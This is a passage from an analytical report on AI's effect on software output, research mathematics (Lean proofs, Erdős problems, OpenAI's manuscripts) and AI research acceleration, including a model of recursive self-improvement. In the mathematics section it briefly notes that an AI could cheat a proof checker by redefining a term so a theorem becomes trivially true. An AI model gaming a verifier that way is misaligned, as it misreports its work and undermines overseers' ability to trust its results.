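The gain also depended on the code's age. In projects created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects, output rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. He and his colleagues think this may help explain METR's earlier result, because the developers in that trial worked on mature projects. Much of the world's important software is old, so a company with many new projects probably gains more than most.

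### Who checks the code

Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by giving the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. When people reviewed AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to merge than comparable changes by the same developer.

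This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures cover a short period and would miss service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may have removed unnecessary checks, or it may have removed useful ones and not yet seen the resulting problems.

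Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 repositories connected with AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a small number of prolific users may account for it. Among "fleet operators", whose work is the most heavily automated, the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

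*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although outsiders know the code less well.

Proactive agents would make code review harder. A developer who asks for a change knows what it is for, but if an agent chooses the change itself, the reviewer must also judge whether anyone needs it.

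### From code to products

A reviewed pull request is still a step short of a finished release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the gains from AI tools from the first lines of code to finished releases, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

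The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which work while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. The table shows the increase in each kind of output about five to seven months after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
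| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The pass-through, meaning the share of an early gain that reaches the final product, is 30 divided by 180, or one sixth. This assumes that commits are the right starting point and that an average commit or release is worth as much as before. Pass-through is a fifth if the calculation starts from pull requests and below 2% if it starts from lines of code. The 180% rise in commits also includes the effect of autonomous agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not, because those agents cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, and pass-through was slightly more than a fifth.

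The averages also give an occasional coder as much weight as a full-time professional. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter made 62% more. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, instead of 109%. Because people often adopt tools when they are about to be busy, some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, a much smaller rise than with interactive agents.

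Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, then

gain at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that input and human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, from which the formula predicts a 54% rise in files changed, and the actual rise was 51%. Applied four more times, it predicts a 9% rise in releases, and the actual rise was 10%.

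With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, and autocomplete had already delivered nearly all of that. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so in this model about half of their effect must come from helping with later steps, such as preparing changes for review. A model with two fitted numbers is too simple to describe a whole industry, and in practice developers can move their time to the slower stages. But it shows why another large rise in coding speed might do little for users unless AI also improves the later stages.

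### What users got

Developers have released more apps and browser extensions. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, then recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000.

Total use of new applications did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new applications received in their first three months, and found that the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

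Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the extra apps did not give people a better choice. The share of apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number that found at least a small audience would still have risen by a third. Some users may have switched to apps that suited them better without using more apps in total. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses, as the company that He and colleagues studied does.

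### A delay or a lasting limit

The gap between code and products could be temporary. Firms built their review and release procedures when code was expensive to write, and they may need years to change them. Computers raised productivity only after firms reorganised work around them. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises firms to form smaller teams and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. AI tools are also taking on later stages of the work. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while autonomous agents now prepare whole pull requests. The data on agents also cover barely a year after their launch, too short a time for many new apps to find users.

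The gap could also last. People have limited time to use software, so doubling the number of apps may not increase use. Someone still has to work out what customers want, and faster coding does not make customers respond sooner. If pass-through stayed at one sixth, a tenfold increase in coding activity would produce only 2.5 times as many releases, and perhaps no increase in use.

The two studies also disagree about why gains grow over time, which affects how quickly the gap might close. At the company, output rose as developers used AI more, although He and colleagues could not separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues attribute more of the growth to better models. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off and then jumped when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model did not change,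 saw no such jump. If better models are the main cause, code output could keep growing faster than firms can reorganise, and the gap would stay open even if each firm were adapting well.

Researchers could help settle the question by measuring pass-through (the growth in customers' use of new releases divided by the growth in merged code) in the same firms every year for several years. They would also record how long finished changes waited for review and release. Randomly chosen teams would redesign their review and release process while others kept the old one and used the same AI tools, which would separate the effect of reorganisation from that of better models. If there is a delay, pass-through would rise over time, first in the redesigned teams. If those teams released more software but customers used no more of it, the limit would be demand, which faster agents cannot remove.

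## Mathematics

Software teams that wrote code faster still had to wait for reviewers and customers. Mathematicians have fewer things to wait for, because they don't need laboratory experiments to check their ideas and a computer can check some of their proofs. Mathematics therefore gives an idea of how fast a science can move without physical limits.

### What a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from theorems it has already accepted. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

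Lean cannot check whether the theorem it verifies is the one mathematicians had in mind. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that worked on a conjecture about density, roughly the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. Mathematicians define density in several ways, because the share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher. The agent proved the conjecture under one definition and disproved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Both formal proofs were correct, but only a person could judge which one answered the original question.

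An AI system could also cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivially true. A checking program called Comparator prevents this by requiring the theorem and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy. People still have to check that the trusted copy is right.

Translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. An OpenAI model settled a famous problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

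### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some famous and some almost forgotten. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them, and 652 were still open in August 2026. For Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, he picked 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Anyone who solved one of these could expect to publish the solution in a leading journal.

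Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem. An attempt ended when the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

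| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

One attempt at all 68 problems costs up to $20,400, or about $10,200 per solution if it solves two. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts and solved five problems, which is at least $44,000 each. Some of that money went on solving the same problems again.

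Paying either price would not guarantee a solution to a chosen problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, while 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems produced no solutions. The figures also exclude the cost of training the model, Bloom's work in choosing the problems, and the time people spend checking the Lean statements and studying the proofs. But they include the cost of writing each proof in Lean, a step mathematicians usually skip when writing for colleagues. A model may have found a correct argument but used up its budget before formalising it.

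The results soon went out of date. By October 29, within three months of the test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list (a quarter) as solved, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before the test.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that this newer, still unreleased model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science,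 and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with faults is probably much higher, because few outsiders had had time to read them. OpenAI says its own audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

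Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The clearest outside support comes from Epoch's list of solved Erdős problems, which links to OpenAI's Lean proofs. The famous claims without such support are best described as unconfirmed.

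### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working together found that it can, even when the force on the fluid is smooth. The agents took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and check the proof in Lean.

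The Lean proof is good evidence that the argument is valid. The Clay Institute has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved and that the proof needs checking, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

Even if the proof stands, the agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing an unusual strategy of stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made it work for simpler equations, but only with a rough force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes making it work with a smooth force as the remaining hurdle. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI to solve a closely related problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies seeing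 their work before they published it, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

### Who chose the questions

None of this work was fully proactive. In Epoch's test, Bloom chose the problems, and the models then worked alone. OpenAI's staff intervened more in the Navier–Stokes effort, although the agents found the proof. The staff launched the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a simpler fluid problem, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

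The October results needed less guidance. According to OpenAI, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI then decided which results were significant enough to publish (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

It is less clear who wrote the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has one of the abilities a proactive researcher needs, although OpenAI still started the evaluation and chose what to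 publish.

Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures only the ability to solve problems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. A direct test of whether AI can pose good questions would let a system choose its own questions in one field for several months. Mathematicians would then rate those questions, mixed with questions from human researchers, without knowing which were which.

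### Why a count of theorems misleads

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had actually found existing papers that Bloom had missed. AI systems have since solved many open problems, but counts of these results are still misleading in subtler ways.

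Results differ greatly in importance. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. A new theorem may also contain few new ideas. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The number of results also depends on whether related manuscripts are counted separately. OpenAI's release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and a family can include consequences of the main result and alternative proofs of it.

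Judging how fast mathematics is moving also requires knowing about the failures. OpenAI said roughly how many problems it had tried, which is an improvement on earlier announcements. Sutherland wants it to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would show what kinds remain out of reach and whether the model had mostly solved the easy ones. If it had, the next 700 results could take much longer because of diminishing returns to research.

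A proof is also valuable for what other mathematicians can do with it. Erdős's problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 qualify, and so does any longer list made by doubling. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could never be much smaller than the largest in a doubling list of the same length. Astra proved him wrong, but its proof doesn't show how many numbers a set needs before its largest falls below a given fraction of the one in the doubling list. Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural, and thinks that a little more work could show how many are needed. A count of theorems would include Astra's disproof but not Bloom's version, although his may be the one that others use.

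### Whether reading is now the limit

Three hours of thinking per result is less time than most mathematicians would need to read the result. Even at three hours each, reading all 722 manuscripts would take one person 2,166 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Refereeing them properly would take far more people. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions. At the same workload per referee, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take about 555 referees.

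Poor writing makes the problem worse. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the release and could not understand the solution. Lean can save referees from checking whether a proof is correct, but they still have to work out why it works and whether the result matters. More than half of the main results have no Lean verification, so referees must check those proofs themselves.

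Finding proofs still limits progress on the hardest problems. Fifty-one of Bloom's 68 problems were open at the end of October, and five Millennium problems remain. For the many open problems that AI can now solve, the limit has moved to reading and selection, but that is not true of mathematics as a whole. Even where AI solves everything it tries, instant proofs would no more than double the pace if finding a proof took half the time between posing a question and using the answer. Nobody has measured that share.

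AI could also shorten the reading by writing clearer explanations and formalising more proofs. Mathematicians are adopting AI quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. When a mathematician poses a question, at least one person is waiting to read the answer. A proactive system that posed its own questions would have no such reader unless it chose questions that people cared about.

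To test fairly how useful the October results are, researchers could follow a random sample of them for two or three years and compare how often mathematicians built on them with how often they built on human papers about similar problems. If the rates were close, research in pure mathematics would already have sped up a great deal, but the effect on the economy could still be small. For example, the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine points out, because real fluids consist of molecules.

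Faster proving could also reduce the supply of good ideas. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warned that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. He said researchers may respond by no longer sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's agents relied on a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published, and fewer mathematicians may be willing to publish such strategies in future.

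## AI research

Agents that write code and prove theorems improve largely because AI companies release better models. If AI speeds up the research behind those models, agents in 2036 could be far more capable than they would be if current trends continued. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of this research AI already does, but each company defines and measures this share itself.

### What the companies report

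Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%.

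Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a fully autonomous system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human help. This is close to a definition of proactive AI. The work Claude leads is still reactive because a person starts it.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. The index also counts a task as led by AI only when it crosses a threshold between two levels, so a modest improvement that moved many tasks past that threshold would look like a large one.

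Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only one step in research. Human code review has since become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Review was also the bottleneck at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

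OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a member of the research staff worked. This figure counts all running time, whether or not the agents achieved anything.

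Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Each researcher ran more experiments, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

OpenAI says its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Outsiders can't easily check the reported rise, because an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

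In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work and had them carry out the complete projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. Still, the agents were evidently better at engineering than at producing research that experts would accept.

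### Whether the models are improving faster

A company could automate much of its research without making faster progress, so measuring the models themselves is also useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

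That is faster than before 2024, but AI's help with research may not be the reason. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of four measures, including the ECI. It attributes the speed-up mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first reasoning models appeared before coding agents were much use to researchers.

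The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times as high as in that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR considers a figure between 1.3 and 3 plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

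Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later at 1.7x for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. For a forecast of AI in general, 1.4 may be the better guide, because one company can speed up partly by catching up with its rivals. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative,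 so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Most of this help came from researchers using AI as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

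### How AI progress could feed itself

AI that helps build better AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI continuing to improve faster and faster even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and all other outside inputs stopped growing, and works out under what conditions it would happen.

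Their basic model is a loop:

1. Researchers find better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power.
2. The more capable model does more of the research.
3. The extra research leads to more new algorithms, and the loop starts again.

The strength of each step in the loop is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The loop's total strength is the product of these elasticities. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make a model 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so 1% better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by 0.6%.

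Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly. They may give researchers something to build on, or they may use up the easy ideas and leave only hard ones. The model adds this direct effect to the loop:

total = direct effect + (algorithms to capability) × (capability to discovery)

If the total is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. A 1% improvement in algorithms then speeds up discoveries by more than 1%, so each year's percentage improvement is larger than the last. If the total is below 1, discoveries still speed up, but by less than the algorithms have improved, and the yearly percentage improvement gradually shrinks unless people add researchers or computing power. The total was well below 1 in industries such as farming and semiconductors, where AI did not yet contribute to research.

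### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that researchers might be able to measure:

return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a given level of capability needs about a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

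The last quantity comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. Doubling that power adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. The model assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as doubling the computing power.

Nobody has properly measured the middle quantity, the extra research per point. The condition holds if 1 × 6.5 × the extra research per point is more than 1, so each ECI point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

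To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code, and assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen increases of 9% multiply to about four, so they estimate that each point raises productivity by 9%. The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

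The 9% could easily be too high. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. In one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third and other inputs stay the same, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point.

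The threshold is uncertain too. By one recent estimate, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI says the share of its research computing power that goes to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very rough", and changing a single input can reverse its conclusion.

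A feedback loop below the threshold for sustaining itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.6, a 1% improvement from an outside source leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. Therefore, a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which was also adding staff and computing power, does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself.

### A year at 9% a point

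If the ECI rises by 14 points a year and each point adds 9% to research productivity, productivity grows about 3.3-fold in a year. Algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year and training computing power four- to fivefold, so in the model better algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in capability. METR found that growth in computing power had not sped up, so for the total pace to double from 100 to 200, the contribution of algorithms would have to rise from 42 to 142. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, compared with the 3.3-fold growth in research productivity.

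The two figures agree closely, but partly by luck. If the pace rose only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, algorithms would need to improve only 1.7 times as fast as before. The calculation also leaves out diminishing returns during the year, which would mean that research productivity had to rise more to produce the same speed-up. A value of 9% a point is consistent with a doubling at Anthropic, but so are several other values.

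Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in five points, so if the internal model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, these estimates, taken literally, mean that Anthropic has already passed the threshold.

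METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence of how much AI speeds up the company's work, because staff answered them with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

A randomised trial would be much more informative. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each team improved the training of new models over several months. Dividing the difference by the gap in ECI scores would give the number missing from the calibration. If that number were well above 15%, a forecast for 2036 would have to allow for several years' worth of AI progress in each calendar year.

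### What could slow it down

Computing power for experiments may be the hardest limit to remove. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but a company could test only twice as many, most ideas would have to wait. OpenAI's data suggest that this computing power is already scarce. When new security rules cut the computing power going to Astra-class models by 59% in August, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

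Nobody knows how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. One attempt to estimate it was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff time and computing power, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers helped little, AI agents doing research would probably run into the same limit.

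Better algorithms may also need ever larger training runs. One study found that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas work only at large scale, progress would stall once computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have found so many such ideas because they expected larger computers every year. With fixed computing power, people or AI systems might look for ideas that make better use of small training runs.

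Data could also run short, since some researchers think most algorithmic progress really comes from better training data. Filtering the data used in early training seems to help only once. But companies can expand the exercises that models practise on later in training, and AI could help design them.

Agents may use up the easy improvements quickly. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI that is good only at this kind of work would speed up growth only until the remaining steps became the bottleneck.

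Human judgement limits the pace for now because people still choose which ideas to pursue, but that may be changing. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is only partial evidence of good research judgement, because choosing between options someone else prepared is easier than thinking of them.

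In a METR note, two of the paper's authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect of each point has probably been rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. The calibration also leaves out a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson and colleagues model this loop in their work on explosive growth. The loop could weaken if governments or local opposition prevented companies from building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

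In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found no significant obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work. The finding also doesn't cover most of the period to 2036.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving slowly at work such as managing a project or working out what customers want.

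Narrow capabilities would probably advance fastest where a computer can check the result, as in programming, games and much of mathematics. An AI system can attempt such tasks many times and learn from each result. It gets less feedback on tasks where success takes months to judge or depends on taste. Broad capabilities would accelerate as well only if each improvement in algorithms kept raising them by about as much as before. If those gains shrink because the right data are missing, AI research could speed up for years while the economy grew hardly any faster.

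Progress on a narrow task could also have wider effects. An AI system trying to score higher on a benchmark might discover a way of learning from very few examples. Models could then learn new kinds of work on the job, and an acceleration that began in programming would spread to many other occupations.

The evidence of acceleration so far is mostly about narrow capabilities. METR warns that the index behind its estimate, the ECI, measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If only these tasks speed up, software teams and mathematicians will get even more code and proofs than they can review, and fields that depend on slow real-world feedback will gain much less. To test whether the improvement is broader, companies could publish separate scores for long projects that experts judge months later, and compare their growth with the ECI's. If both grew equally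 fast, that would be a reason to raise the forecast for the whole economy.

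## Laboratory science and medicine

Biology is a hard test of whether faster thinking speeds up a science, because its experiments can be slow. A programmer can test new code in seconds, but a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and a doctor may wait years to see whether a treatment works. Biology also matters more to most people than theorems do, because it leads to medicine.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in a decade

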